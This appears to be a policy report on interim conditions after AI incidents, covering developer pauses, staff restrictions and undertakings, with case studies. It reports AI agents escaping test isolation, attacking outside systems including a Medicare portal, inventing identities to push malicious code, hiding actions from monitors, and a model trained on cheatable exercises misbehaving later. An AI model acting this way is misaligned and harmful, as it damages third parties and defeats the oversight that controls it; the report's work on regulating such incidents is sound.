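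Researchers at the company trained a model on 80 real exercises that allowed cheating, then put it in simulated hacking tests. It broke out of its simulated environment and attacked other companies' simulated systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. The faulty exercises were far more concentrated than in normal training, and another model simulated the results of every action, so the experiment can't show how much cheating in training contributed to the real incidents. It still gives officials a reason to inspect a model's training after an incident in a test, when they might otherwise look only at the test.

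### The UK institute's suspension

AISI had to stop its own work after an incident on 28 July. It had given agents internet access to see what they could do, with the developers' filters off. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and found that an agent had tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. The agent had invented identities to persuade the person in charge to accept the code, but he refused. Within an hour of the alert, AISI stopped all related tests, cut its staff's access to the most capable models and isolated the machines. By then the agents had been misbehaving undetected for up to three days, because nothing was monitoring the test as it ran.

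In August AISI said it would make three changes before resuming its highest-risk tests: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests. On 1 October, AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three and could resume most of its evaluations. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's computer security agency, supported the work.

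Suspending these tests has a drawback, because the government uses them to learn what new models can do. Simulations can provide some of this information. In the week of the restart, AISI published results from simulated tests in which Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Simulations cannot fully replace live tests, however, because a model may recognise that it is in a simulation.

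### The case for and against self-imposed limits

| Pause | What stopped | How long | Terms for restarting | Who decided they were met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to August | Research jobs with code or internet tools, then training of its latest models | Two weeks for most of the training, until 28 August for the largest run | Stronger isolation and monitoring, and an unstated amount of evidence about behaviour | OpenAI |
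| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Agents attack the research systems and staff fix the flaws | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, August | Hacking tests and riskier training exercises | Up to several weeks, with some exercises still paused on 31 August | Live blocking, stronger isolation and rules for outside testers | Anthropic |
| AISI, July to October | Its highest-risk hacking tests | About nine weeks | Three changes, published in advance | AISI |

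No outside authority is known to have ordered any of these pauses or approved a restart. The main advantage of self-imposed pauses was speed. No regulator could have stopped AISI's tests within an hour, and an official new to OpenAI's systems could not have sorted its safe research jobs from unsafe ones in a few weeks. The limits also burdened the companies. OpenAI delayed its own training and, as it said in November, held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. But investigators and the press were watching by then, so this restraint is weak evidence of what a developer would do unobserved.

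A developer's self-interest matters most when it decides whether to restart. It loses money and ground to its rivals each day its training is on hold, and it alone decides when the evidence is good enough. OpenAI's record here is poor. It restarted tests too soon in early July, and the September escape came less than a month after it restarted its largest run. A safety advisory group may review such decisions and a board committee oversees them, but both belong to the company and its parent foundation.

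AISI, which has no product to sell, made a similar mistake. It admits that it was too slow to revisit its decision to allow internet access as models improved. An organisation can therefore misjudge a risky practice because it is familiar, even without a commercial motive. An outside reviewer might have questioned AISI's practice sooner.

Late disclosure makes a developer's judgement of itself harder to correct. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October, three weeks later. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood, which had reviewed the July agents, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier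 AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic began the search that uncovered its own three incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed the July attack.

AISI handled disclosure better because it published its restart terms about two months before it resumed, so outsiders could at least compare its promises with its reports. The terms were still vague, since "real-time monitoring" could describe a good or a bad system.

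The developer is best placed to decide when to stop work, but its conflict of interest is greatest when it decides whether to restart. This suggests letting it stop immediately on its own authority but requiring an outsider's agreement to resume.

### Ordering and checking the same limits

Few officials could impose these limits today. The EU and Chinese rules exclude unreleased models, and an American official would probably need a court order or the developer's consent.

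The largest training runs would be easiest to check because they occupy many chips for a long time, so an inspector could compare the developer's claims with records from its data centres. The order should define a large run by the computing power it uses, because "largest planned run" depends on the developer's plans, and "models of Sol capability or higher", OpenAI's threshold for its monitoring rule, depends on the developer's own measurements. The order should also add together runs that train the same model, so that the developer can't split one large run into several small ones.

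A system such as Control Room would let inspectors check smaller jobs too, because it records which jobs have permission to run. An inspector could compare those records with chip activity to find jobs that had avoided the system. The Insider reports that OpenAI says it looks for such jobs itself. Other developers may have no equivalent system, and an order could require them to build one.

For offline training, the best check is an attack from the inside by people or models that the developer did not choose. AISI has the skills to do this and recent experience of its own agents causing trouble, but it can only work with developers that give it access. OpenAI has agreed to give four outside assessors access to models and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so the practical obstacles to inspection can be overcome.

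Internal use is harder to check than training or testing, because employees work with a model all day on many tasks, and the records contain trade secrets and private messages. An inspector could more easily check which accounts a model has and what each can change than review everything it does.

A regulator could add a restart rule to these checks. The developer would submit its safety case and test results before resuming a large run, and the run could go ahead unless the regulator objected within ten days. Had such a rule applied in September, officials would have seen OpenAI's results before 1 October instead of reading about them on 23 October. It might also have nearly doubled an 11-day pause, so the rule would suit the largest runs better than minor tests. Ten days is also a short time to judge an unfamiliar safety case, and a regulator without its own specialists would probably approve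 whatever it received.

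## Restrictions on staff and decision-makers

OpenAI's and Anthropic's own managers decided when their companies' pauses ended. An interim condition can instead restrict the people involved, by controlling who may run a risky test, approve a release or deal with investigators. Regulators have long restricted individual doctors and pilots during inquiries, but no regulator is known to have imposed such a condition on an AI developer. The June directive against Fable 5 barred Anthropic's foreign employees from two models, but because of their nationality, not their conduct. Any account of how these conditions would work in AI is therefore inferred from other professions and from how developers have treated their own staff.

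### Ways to restrict a person

The strictest option is to stand someone down, which bars them from work until the inquiry establishes what they did. A milder option is to withdraw some of their credentials (the passwords, keys and permissions that let them use company systems). For example, an engineer might lose the ability to launch hacking tests but keep email and access to old code.

Companies can be bad at withdrawing credentials. Jasmine Wang, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired around 1 October 2026, said she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access to an executive's email. She said it never did, and that she then opened a sensitive message by mistake, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI said the access itself was not the problem. Anyone checking compliance should look at which permissions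 still work, because a request to remove them doesn't show that they were removed.

Under a second-approver rule, nobody can make a listed decision alone. If one manager approves 20% of unsafe tests, and a second manager judges just as well and independently, both will approve only 4% of them. If the second manager signs without looking half the time, both will approve 12%. The rule therefore works best for a few serious decisions, such as running a test without safeguards, and the second approver should not report to the first.

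An executive can also be recused from a decision, so that someone else makes it while the executive keeps the job. Twenty House Democrats gave a reason for doing this in a letter to OpenAI on 29 October. They wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives answered that quick testing was needed to meet release dates, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*. The lawmakers were relying on the New York Times, and no inquiry has confirmed the account. If it is true, people with release dates to meet were also judging whether the tests were safe. A regulator could move such decisions to a board committee. This would matter most for a chief executive, because almost everyone else in the company reports to them.

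Finally, a condition can keep the people under suspicion from running the inquiry. They should still answer questions but not choose which records investigators see. At OpenAI, Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups away from the company's intellectual property, while Tomek Korbak, the researcher who served as METR's technical contact, worried that METR would get too little access. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI eventually allowed a limited inquiry. Both concerns were reasonable, but the company under investigation decided how much access to give.

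### Interim orders against doctors

The General Medical Council (GMC), which registers doctors in the United Kingdom, can refer a doctor to an Interim Orders Tribunal at any point after it opens an investigation, and does so if an interim order "may be needed". The tribunal, which a separate service runs, applies a stricter test. Under section 41A of the *Medical Act 1983*, it must be satisfied that an order is necessary to protect the public, or is otherwise in the public interest or the doctor's own interests.

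The tribunal assesses how credible the allegations are and how much risk the doctor poses in the meantime, but does not decide whether the allegations are true. According to the GMC's *Decisions on interim orders (Doctors)*, a referral may be premature if the only evidence is hearsay or speculation, but a lack of corroboration early in an inquiry is not a reason to wait.

Public confidence alone can also justify an order, even if the doctor poses no immediate danger to patients. Copying this rule for AI would be risky because, after a notorious incident, the public might want someone suspended whether or not that person was dangerous.

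Before suspending a doctor, the tribunal must consider whether conditions would be enough. The GMC requires conditions to be "appropriate, workable and measurable". An appropriate condition addresses the risk the tribunal has identified. A workable condition can reduce that risk, and the tribunal must expect the doctor to comply with it. A measurable condition is specific enough for someone to check. Blake Morgan's *Challenging interim orders* gives the example of a doctor who had to tell any new employer about her conditions. The tribunal kept her order in place after reviews in March and August 2022.

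An order barring an AI executive from approving any test with safeguards removed would be verifiable, because an inspector could look up who approved each test. The inspector would have no comparable way to verify that the executive had followed an order to "give proper weight to safety."

The courts enforce the preference for conditions over suspension. Kingsley Napley's *High Court Quashes Interim Suspension Order* (2022) describes a general practitioner whom a tribunal suspended for 18 months in November 2021, although he had worked for more than 15 years without a complaint. About five months later the High Court overturned the suspension. The judge found the tribunal's reasons inadequate and the suspension disproportionate, and invited the tribunal to consider conditions instead (Docherty, 2022).

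An order can last up to 18 months. The tribunal must review it within six months and at least every six months after that, and the doctor can ask for an earlier review once three months have passed since the last one. At each review the tribunal can keep, change or end the order, or replace a suspension with conditions. The GMC must ask a court to extend an order beyond its original period, and the court can add up to 12 months at a time.

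The number of extensions is unlimited, so 18 months is not a firm maximum. One doctor, Webberley, received interim conditions in May 2017 and a suspension in November 2018, according to Capsticks' *Duty of candour when applying to the Court*. The High Court extended the suspension in 2019 and again from December 2021. By then she had been restricted or suspended for more than four and a half years, and the tribunal hearing her case had still not decided the facts.

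### Emergency orders against pilots

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can act faster because the hearing comes afterwards. A pilot who appeals a suspension can normally keep flying until the appeal is over, but under section 44709 of title 49 of the US Code, the FAA can declare an emergency, and the order takes effect immediately.

The pilot has 48 hours to challenge the claim that there is an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, must answer within five days. If it finds no emergency, the pilot can fly while the appeal continues. The Board must decide the whole appeal within 60 days of its filing.

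Some emergency orders are final decisions that take effect early, not interim measures. The FAA can suspend a pilot's certificate until the pilot passes a new test, which is close to an interim condition with an exit criterion. It can also revoke the certificate, as it did with the two pilots of a Northwest Airlines flight six days after they flew about 150 miles past Minneapolis in October 2009.

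The AI Kill Switch bill sets the same 48-hour and five-day deadlines when an AI company objects to an order. However, the Department of Homeland Security would review its own order, whereas a pilot gets an outside opinion.

A regulator might combine the two systems for AI staff. An employee suspected of misusing a model could do serious damage before a tribunal met, so an immediate order with a review within days makes sense at the start. The British rules suit the following months, when there is time to replace a suspension with a narrower restriction.

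Neither system can be applied directly to AI developers, because nobody licenses AI researchers. An official would have to order the developer to restrict the employee, who could then move to a rival that the order did not bind. The GMC faces a similar problem when a hospital imposes its own restrictions on a doctor. It accepts these in place of an interim order only if they cover all the doctor's work and would still apply if the doctor changed jobs.

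### Which incidents they suit

Staff restrictions work best when the danger comes from an identifiable person. If an employee used an unreleased model to attack a bank, or tried to copy the model's weights, suspending that employee would remove much of the risk with little disruption for anyone else.

Restrictions on staff also suit cases of concealment. After Cruise misrepresented its October 2023 accident to regulators, it dismissed nine executives that December, while outside lawyers were still examining what had happened. Instead of requiring dismissals, a regulator could have asked Cruise to have other people handle its dealings with regulators until the lawyers reported.

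Staff restrictions are a much worse fit for the Hugging Face attack. Nobody told the agents to attack the company. They got out through weaknesses in the isolation, nobody had turned on the monitoring for those tests, and the staff who handled the July outage did not understand the warnings from May. Suspending any one engineer would have left the other faults in place. ITPro reports that California's attorney general blames an "internal culture" that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. If he is right, the fault extends well beyond the people a regulator could suspend.

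Recusal could still have helped. Even if the person who allowed the tests to run without monitoring had broken no rule, someone else could have decided when to restart them.

### Keeping the people who can fix the system

The people closest to a failure may be the only ones who know how to repair it. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how much knowledge a company can lose at once, although OpenAI acted for its own stated reasons and not as an interim measure. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Mikita Balesni had both worked on the Hugging Face inquiry. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an observer who considered the three central to that inquiry and to the effort to keep models' reasoning readable.

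Staff who are recused from decisions can still do repair work. For example, an engineer who designed a closed network that agents escaped from can explain the design to investigators and write the fix, while an engineer from another team reviews each change and someone else decides whether to restart. Investigators should copy the logs before she begins, so that she can't alter the evidence, even by accident. If they suspect she deliberately helped the agents, this arrangement is unsafe, and she should lose her access but still explain the system to them.

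Fear of suspension can also stop people from reporting mistakes. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. He has an interest in the dispute, and no independent party has measured the effect. OpenAI denies firing anyone for raising concerns and promises to remain "extremely forgiving of our team making good-faith mistakes", according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026).

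In American aviation, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to a confidential NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a suspension or fine. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that show the pilot is not competent to fly. An AI regulator could similarly promise not to suspend an employee who promptly reported an honest mistake, while keeping the power to change that person's duties if the danger continued.

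### Agents' accounts and permissions

When an AI agent causes an incident without being told to, the closest equivalent to a staff restriction is a limit on the agent's accounts and permissions.

| Restriction on a person | Equivalent for an agent | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw credentials | Revoke its accounts and keys | It may find or steal others |
| Stand the person down | Stop the job | Another copy of the model can take up the same work |
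| Require a second approver | Have a person or another model approve risky actions | A person may be too slow, and another model may have the same fault |
| Recuse from a decision | Bar the model from judging its own safety tests | Models built from it may have the same tendencies |
| Keep out of the inquiry | Use a different developer's model to search the logs | That model may miss things or refuse the work |

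The comparison is weakest for credentials. The Insider reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers with stolen credentials, so revoking the accounts OpenAI had given them would not have been enough. An agent's permissions also have to limit which systems it can reach, whatever credentials it presents.

A British tribunal can rely on conditions partly because it can expect a doctor to follow them. It considers whether the doctor complied with earlier orders, and a doctor who breaks the conditions risks suspension. An AI agent has no career to lose, and OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they had done, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A written instruction is therefore a poor substitute for software that blocks prohibited actions.

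An agent may also work through an employee's account. If a developer takes a researcher off duty but leaves her agents running, the agents may still have the access she lost. An order to withdraw a person's credentials should also require the developer to stop any jobs that person started, or move them to someone else's supervision.

### Fairness to the people restricted

A suspension can make a person look guilty, so the order and any public announcement should state that nobody has found them at fault. The developer should also keep paying them in full, because a restriction meant only to reduce risk would otherwise punish someone who may have done nothing wrong.

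A person should also be told what the concern is and have a chance to answer it. Doctors get that chance before the tribunal makes an order, and pilots get it soon after an emergency order takes effect. The three OpenAI researchers say they had much less. According to Forlini, Korbak said the company's head of safety told him he had lost the company's trust, and a guard then took his badge and walked him out. All three say they never received a written explanation of what information they were accused of mishandling. OpenAI says an internal investigation found clear breaches of its policies. No court or regulator has decided who is right, but a written allegation and an independent reviewer would have made the dispute easier to settle.

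Standing people down can also be a way to silence them. British law offers some protection through interim relief, which employees can seek within seven days of dismissal if they say they were dismissed for whistleblowing. A tribunal can order the employer to take them back or keep them suspended on full pay until the full hearing. The threshold is high and most applications fail, according to guidance from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026).

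California's SB 53 lets a court protect some AI employees who report dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The law's list of recipients does not include outside safety groups such as METR, although an employee may be more comfortable approaching them than a government lawyer. The House Democrats have asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

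A regulator could go further and require a developer to notify it, with written reasons, before dismissing anyone who had reported an incident or helped investigators. Because this rule might protect someone who had leaked secrets or tampered with evidence, the developer should still be able to cut off that person's access immediately, provided it kept paying them until the regulator had considered its reasons.

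## Undertakings and other promises

Officials can ask a developer to promise what they can't order it to do. Several limits that AI developers accepted in 2026 came about this way, including OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's commitments to the Commerce Department. An undertaking is a more formal promise, usually written, that a company gives to a regulator or court. Whether anyone can enforce it depends on who received it and under which law.

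### From offer to breach

A company usually offers an undertaking because it expects something worse otherwise, such as a court order or a public fight with its regulator. It helps write the terms and often doesn't have to admit wrongdoing. The regulator gets a limit on the company's operations within days, without having to prove a case.

The company's lawyers normally write the first draft. They know its systems better than the regulator does, so the terms are more likely to work in practice. But they have a reason to use phrases such as "will use reasonable efforts to improve", which a company can hardly break. The regulator has to replace those phrases with actions, dates and numbers that an outsider could check.

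If the regulator publishes the undertaking, customers, victims and employees can notice breaches that the regulator would miss. The regulator can use a confidential annex for details that are dangerous to publish, such as an unfixed security flaw in a developer's network.

AI developers will need to vary their undertakings often, because their models and monitoring tools change within weeks. A promise that a company can rewrite alone is worth little, so the company usually needs the regulator's consent to change it, or the judge's if it made the promise to a court.

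A company can break an undertaking by accident. In 2009 Microsoft promised the European Commission to show European Windows users a screen offering a choice of web browsers. A 2011 Windows update left the screen out, and about 15 million users did not see it over the next 14 months. Microsoft blamed a technical error, and the Commission fined it €561 million in 2013. An update at an AI developer could switch off a safeguard in the same way, so an undertaking should require the company to check its compliance after each update and report its own breaches.

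### How much force a promise has

The weakest promise is a public statement, such as a blog post about better safeguards. Nobody can make the company keep it, although the FTC can treat a promise that misled American customers as deception. A voluntary accord adds other signatories and sometimes deadlines, so breaking it is more embarrassing, but still legal.

An undertaking to a regulator has legal force if a statute provides for it. In Australia, the regulator must still go to court before a company faces any consequence for breaching one. If a regulator makes a company's commitment binding through its own decision, it can usually punish a breach directly, as the European Commission did with Microsoft.

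An undertaking to a court is the strongest form of promise, because it has much the same effect as an injunction. Breaking it is contempt of court, for which a judge can fine the company and, in serious cases, jail the directors responsible.

This ranking changes if the official has another power to use, as California did with its control over Cruise's permits. Anthropic's promises to the Commerce Department carry weight for the same reason, although they do not appear to be undertakings under any statute. Regulators without such a power most need a formal undertaking but have the least leverage to get one.

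### The law in Australia, the EU and Britain

Several Australian regulators can accept court-enforceable undertakings. Under section 87B of the Competition and Consumer Act 2010, the competition regulator can accept a written undertaking on any matter where it has a power or function under most parts of the Act. It cannot compel a company to offer one. The company can withdraw or vary the undertaking only with the regulator's consent, and the regulator keeps a public register of undertakings.

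If the regulator thinks the company has broken the undertaking, it applies to the Federal Court. A judge who agrees can order the company to comply, to compensate anyone who lost money, and to pay the government up to the amount the company gained from the breach. For an AI developer, that gain would be hard to calculate, because nobody knows what a week of unmonitored training is worth. This is one reason a regulator might also want a financial guarantee.

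The EU's AI Act also provides for binding commitments, in Article 93(3). Before the Commission requests a measure, its AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer of a general-purpose model. If the Act classes the model as posing systemic risk, which roughly means it is among the most capable, the developer can offer commitments to reduce that risk. The Commission can then make them binding by decision and declare that there are "no further grounds for action".

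That declaration makes Article 93(3) a poor fit for an interim condition, because the Commission would be closing its case while it still needed answers. Enforcement is also uncertain. Article 101 does not list breaking a binding commitment as a ground for a fine, although the Commission must take commitments into account when setting the size of a fine. The Commission could probably respond to a breach with a request under Article 93(1), but the developer would gain time.

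The Commission obtained more checkable terms from X (formerly Twitter) under a different law, the Digital Services Act. The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance* describes a plan to improve X's public database of advertisements and researchers' access to its data. X has six months to make the changes, and must then submit an independent audit and carry out all the auditor's recommendations. The board of national regulators that the Commission consulted still called the plan and its audit measures insufficient. The Commission had already found a breach and fined X, so these terms are meant to fix problems after an inquiry, but the deadline and the audit would also suit an interim undertaking.

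In British financial regulation, a firm can ask the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to impose a requirement on it under section 55L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Lawyers call this a voluntary requirement, though the firm often asks because the FCA has said it will otherwise act on its own initiative. Once the FCA agrees, the requirement binds the firm like any other, so the FCA can fine the firm for a breach, and the firm can't change the terms without the FCA's agreement.

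In September 2021, while the FCA was concerned about its checks for financial crime, Starling Bank agreed to a voluntary requirement not to open accounts for new high-risk customers. By November 2023 it had opened more than 54,000 accounts for 49,000 such customers. The FCA fined it about £29 million in October 2024 for this and for wider failings. The requirement was clear and the FCA could punish a breach, yet the breaches went on for two years. A precise undertaking is of little use unless someone tests whether the company's systems carry it out.

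The FCA has this power only over firms it authorises, so it could use it on a bank that deploys an AI model but not on a developer with no financial licence.

### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, came closest to imposing a complete set of interim conditions on an AI developer. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. Ten days earlier, a fault in ChatGPT had exposed some users' conversations and payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not tell people it was doing so, and that ChatGPT gave false information about people and had no safeguards to keep young children out.

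OpenAI could not run ChatGPT for Italians without processing their data, so it blocked the service in Italy. It had 20 days to tell the Garante what it would do, and risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. On 5 April its executives met the Garante by video and offered to make changes.

On 11 April the Garante turned the talks into an order with dates. It would suspend the ban if OpenAI met most of the conditions by 30 April. The company had to:

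- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and rely on consent or legitimate interest;
- let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data and ask it to correct or delete false information;
- ask Italian users their age when the service returned.

The Garante set later dates for the rest. OpenAI had to run a public information campaign by 15 May, submit a plan for verifying ages by 31 May and have the system working by 30 September.

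ChatGPT returned on 28 April, two days before the deadline. OpenAI had published the notice, created an objection form for people across Europe and added age questions. It said that correcting the model's false statements was not yet technically possible, so it offered deletion instead. The Garante accepted this and kept its inquiry open. An official who sets conditions for an AI model may have to make the same compromise if the developer does not know how to do what the law requires.

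The Garante imposed these terms, so OpenAI's promises were not an undertaking in the strict sense. OpenAI helped shape them, though, and the Garante could have reinstated the ban if the company had broken them. The two-stage timetable is worth copying because it restored the service quickly without waiting for the hardest change. The inquiry lasted until December 2024, when the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

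### X and Grok in Ireland

In 2024 X was using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, a chatbot. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X for the whole EU, asked the company to stop and to delay the next version of Grok. X refused, and the regulator went to the Irish High Court under section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which lets it ask a judge to suspend data processing when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. According to the Commission's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024), no lead regulator in the EU had taken such action before.

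The hearing on 8 August shows how a judge can require an undertaking without deciding the case. X asked for more time to respond. It said that it complied with the law, that it had used less than 0.001% of Europeans' public posts, and that the "draconian" orders could stop it from running the platform in Europe. Echo Live's *Twitter agrees to temporarily stop processing European user data* reports that Ms Justice Reynolds was reluctant to grant a delay. X had started using the posts in May but did not add a specific opt-out until mid-July, and it admitted that a technical mistake had kept the opt-out from some users. The judge required an undertaking first, and X's barrister promised that X would stop the processing at 10.30 the next morning and not resume it before the case returned in September.

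The undertaking covered posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024. On 4 September, 27 days after X gave the undertaking, the judge struck out the case because X had agreed to keep to it permanently (Data Protection Commission, 2024). The court did not rule on whether X had broken the law. The regulator asked the EU's data-protection board for an opinion on AI training in general, and opened an inquiry into X's use of public posts in April 2025 (Data Protection Commission, 2025).

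Outsiders can't be sure what X promised, because neither of the regulator's 2024 announcements reproduced the undertaking's wording. The regulator described a halt to training Grok on the posts, while Echo Live reported that the promise covered any of X's AI systems. Bloomberg's *Musk's X Bows to EU Data Protection Demands on Grok AI Scraping* (2024) reported that X would delete the data, though neither announcement mentions deletion.

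It is also unclear whether X made its permanent promise to the court or only to the regulator. Breaking a promise to the court would be contempt, but otherwise the regulator might have to start a new case. Neither announcement covers the version of Grok that X had already trained. The judge had remarked in August that X seemed to have used the data for the first Grok, and a promise to stop using posts doesn't remove what a model has learned from them.

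The undertaking was also too narrow to help with the next dispute. In late October 2026 Grok Bot, X's AI agent, began collecting information about people who were not using it, such as holiday photos they had sent to a friend who was. UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X AI training on Grok Bot data* reports that the regulator asked X to stop training on this material and X agreed, and it mentions no court application. X's experience in 2024 may have made it more willing to agree, though nobody has shown that. X made only an informal promise, and the regulator would have to go to court if X broke it.

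### The Medicare incident

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read internal program files and settings and left a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

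OpenAI's delay in reporting the break-in did more damage to its reputation than the break-in itself. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and texts tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of old tests, but OpenAI did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. It emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff there opened the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the incident nine days after the email.

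OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). By then, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without the email.

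Kwon promised that OpenAI would notify affected organisations immediately, even with partial information, update them regularly, and set up a local taskforce. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he also promised the company would review its agents' tests back to November 2025 and add monitoring when it trained new models. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* adds that OpenAI now had real-time alarms for when a model in testing used the internet in a way it shouldn't, which had let it warn New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but it is a single case that OpenAI reported about itself.

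"Immediately" also doesn't specify when the notice period begins. OpenAI took almost two months to notice the Medicare incident, and it sent its email 29 days after its staff had recorded it. A promise of prompt notice shortens only the delay in reporting. The delay in detection depends on monitoring, and Kwon gave no figure for how quickly the new alarms should detect a breach.

Nobody can enforce these promises. A witness who lies to an Australian parliamentary committee can be in contempt of parliament, but failing to keep a promise is not a lie unless the witness never meant to keep it. Parliamentary privilege also generally stops a court from using statements to a committee to show that the speaker misled people. If OpenAI had published the same words on its website for customers, the competition regulator would have had a better chance of suing over them.

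The government could have asked for a court-enforceable undertaking, but it isn't obvious which regulator could have accepted one. The privacy regulator can accept one only in a privacy matter, and OpenAI says the agent saw no personal information. The competition regulator can accept one only in a competition or consumer matter. Australia's proposed AI regulator could fill this gap if parliament lets it accept undertakings. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would welcome mandatory incident reporting, which would replace Kwon's first promise with a legal duty.

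### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, a week before Kwon's testimony, President Trump and one executive each from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

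Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the four layers of control that each company promised. Each company's technical controls must monitor models during training and use and ensure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team must check that the controls work, an outside auditor must assess them independently, and a committee of independent directors must oversee the whole arrangement.

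The accord avoids one objection to restricting a single developer, because it applies to several rivals at once. But it has no trigger or end date, because it does not respond to a particular incident, and it sets no consequences for a breach. Trump called it "morally binding". Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, said it lets the companies "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). The text supports her criticism. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, it names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose an auditor and a test that suit it.

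The companies agreed on 3 December that each would form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Each will also "aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An outsider can therefore ask on 1 January whether each company has an auditor, but the dates do not help anyone judge how good the auditor is or whether the company acts on the findings.

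The FTC could still treat a false claim of compliance as deception, so a company that says little about its compliance would run less risk.

The table ranks the promises that AI developers have made since 2023, from the most enforceable to the least.

| Promise | Who could enforce it | What could follow a breach |
|---|---|---|
| X to the Irish High Court, August 2024 | The court, at the regulator's request | Contempt of court, at least until the judge struck out the case |
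| OpenAI to the Garante, April 2023 | The Garante | A renewed ban or a fine |
| Anthropic to the US Commerce Department, June 2026 | The department | A renewed licence requirement |
| X to the Irish regulator, November 2026 | Nobody directly | The regulator could ask a court for an order |
| The White House Accord, September 2026 | Nobody directly | An FTC case if a company lied about complying |
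| OpenAI to Australia's parliament, October 2026 | Nobody | Criticism, or a new law |

### Making a vague promise checkable

Suppose a developer's agents have broken into a government website, and it offers to "strengthen monitoring". A company could keep that promise by hiring one more analyst. A regulator with the power to accept undertakings might negotiate this instead:

> From 1 November 2026 to 30 April 2027, the company will run monitoring software on every training or test job in which a model can use tools. The software will alert an employee on duty within five minutes of any attempt to reach a system that is not listed in Annex A. The job will stop automatically unless that employee records a reason to continue within 30 minutes. Each month a tester approved by the regulator will stage 200 attempts to reach unlisted systems. If the software misses more than four, the company will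 stop the jobs that the software covers until it passes a new test. The company will tell the regulator within 48 hours if any job has run without the software. It will tell the owner of any outside system within 48 hours of first suspecting that a model has entered that system without permission. The company may change these terms only with the regulator's written consent.

The words "every training or test job" would close the gap that OpenAI's monitoring had in July. The words "first suspecting" start the notice period early. Under this clause, OpenAI would have had to warn Services Australia by 14 August at the latest, 27 days before it did.

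A limit of four misses in 200 attempts separates good software from mediocre software fairly well in a single monthly test. Software with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 95% chance of passing, while software with a true miss rate of 5% has less than a 3% chance. Over six monthly tests, however, the good software has about a 27% chance of failing at least once by bad luck. A failed test should therefore lead to a quick retest, and the regulator should not treat it as a breach of the undertaking.

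These figures assume that misses are independent, which may not be true of real software. A monitor might catch every attempt to open a forbidden website but miss every attempt to send data through a permitted service. The tester should vary the staged attempts and keep them secret, or the developer could tune the software to the test. The developer will also want a long Annex A, because its models can reach every system on the list without setting off an alarm. The regulator should ask for a reason for each entry.

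## Bonds, escrow and insurance

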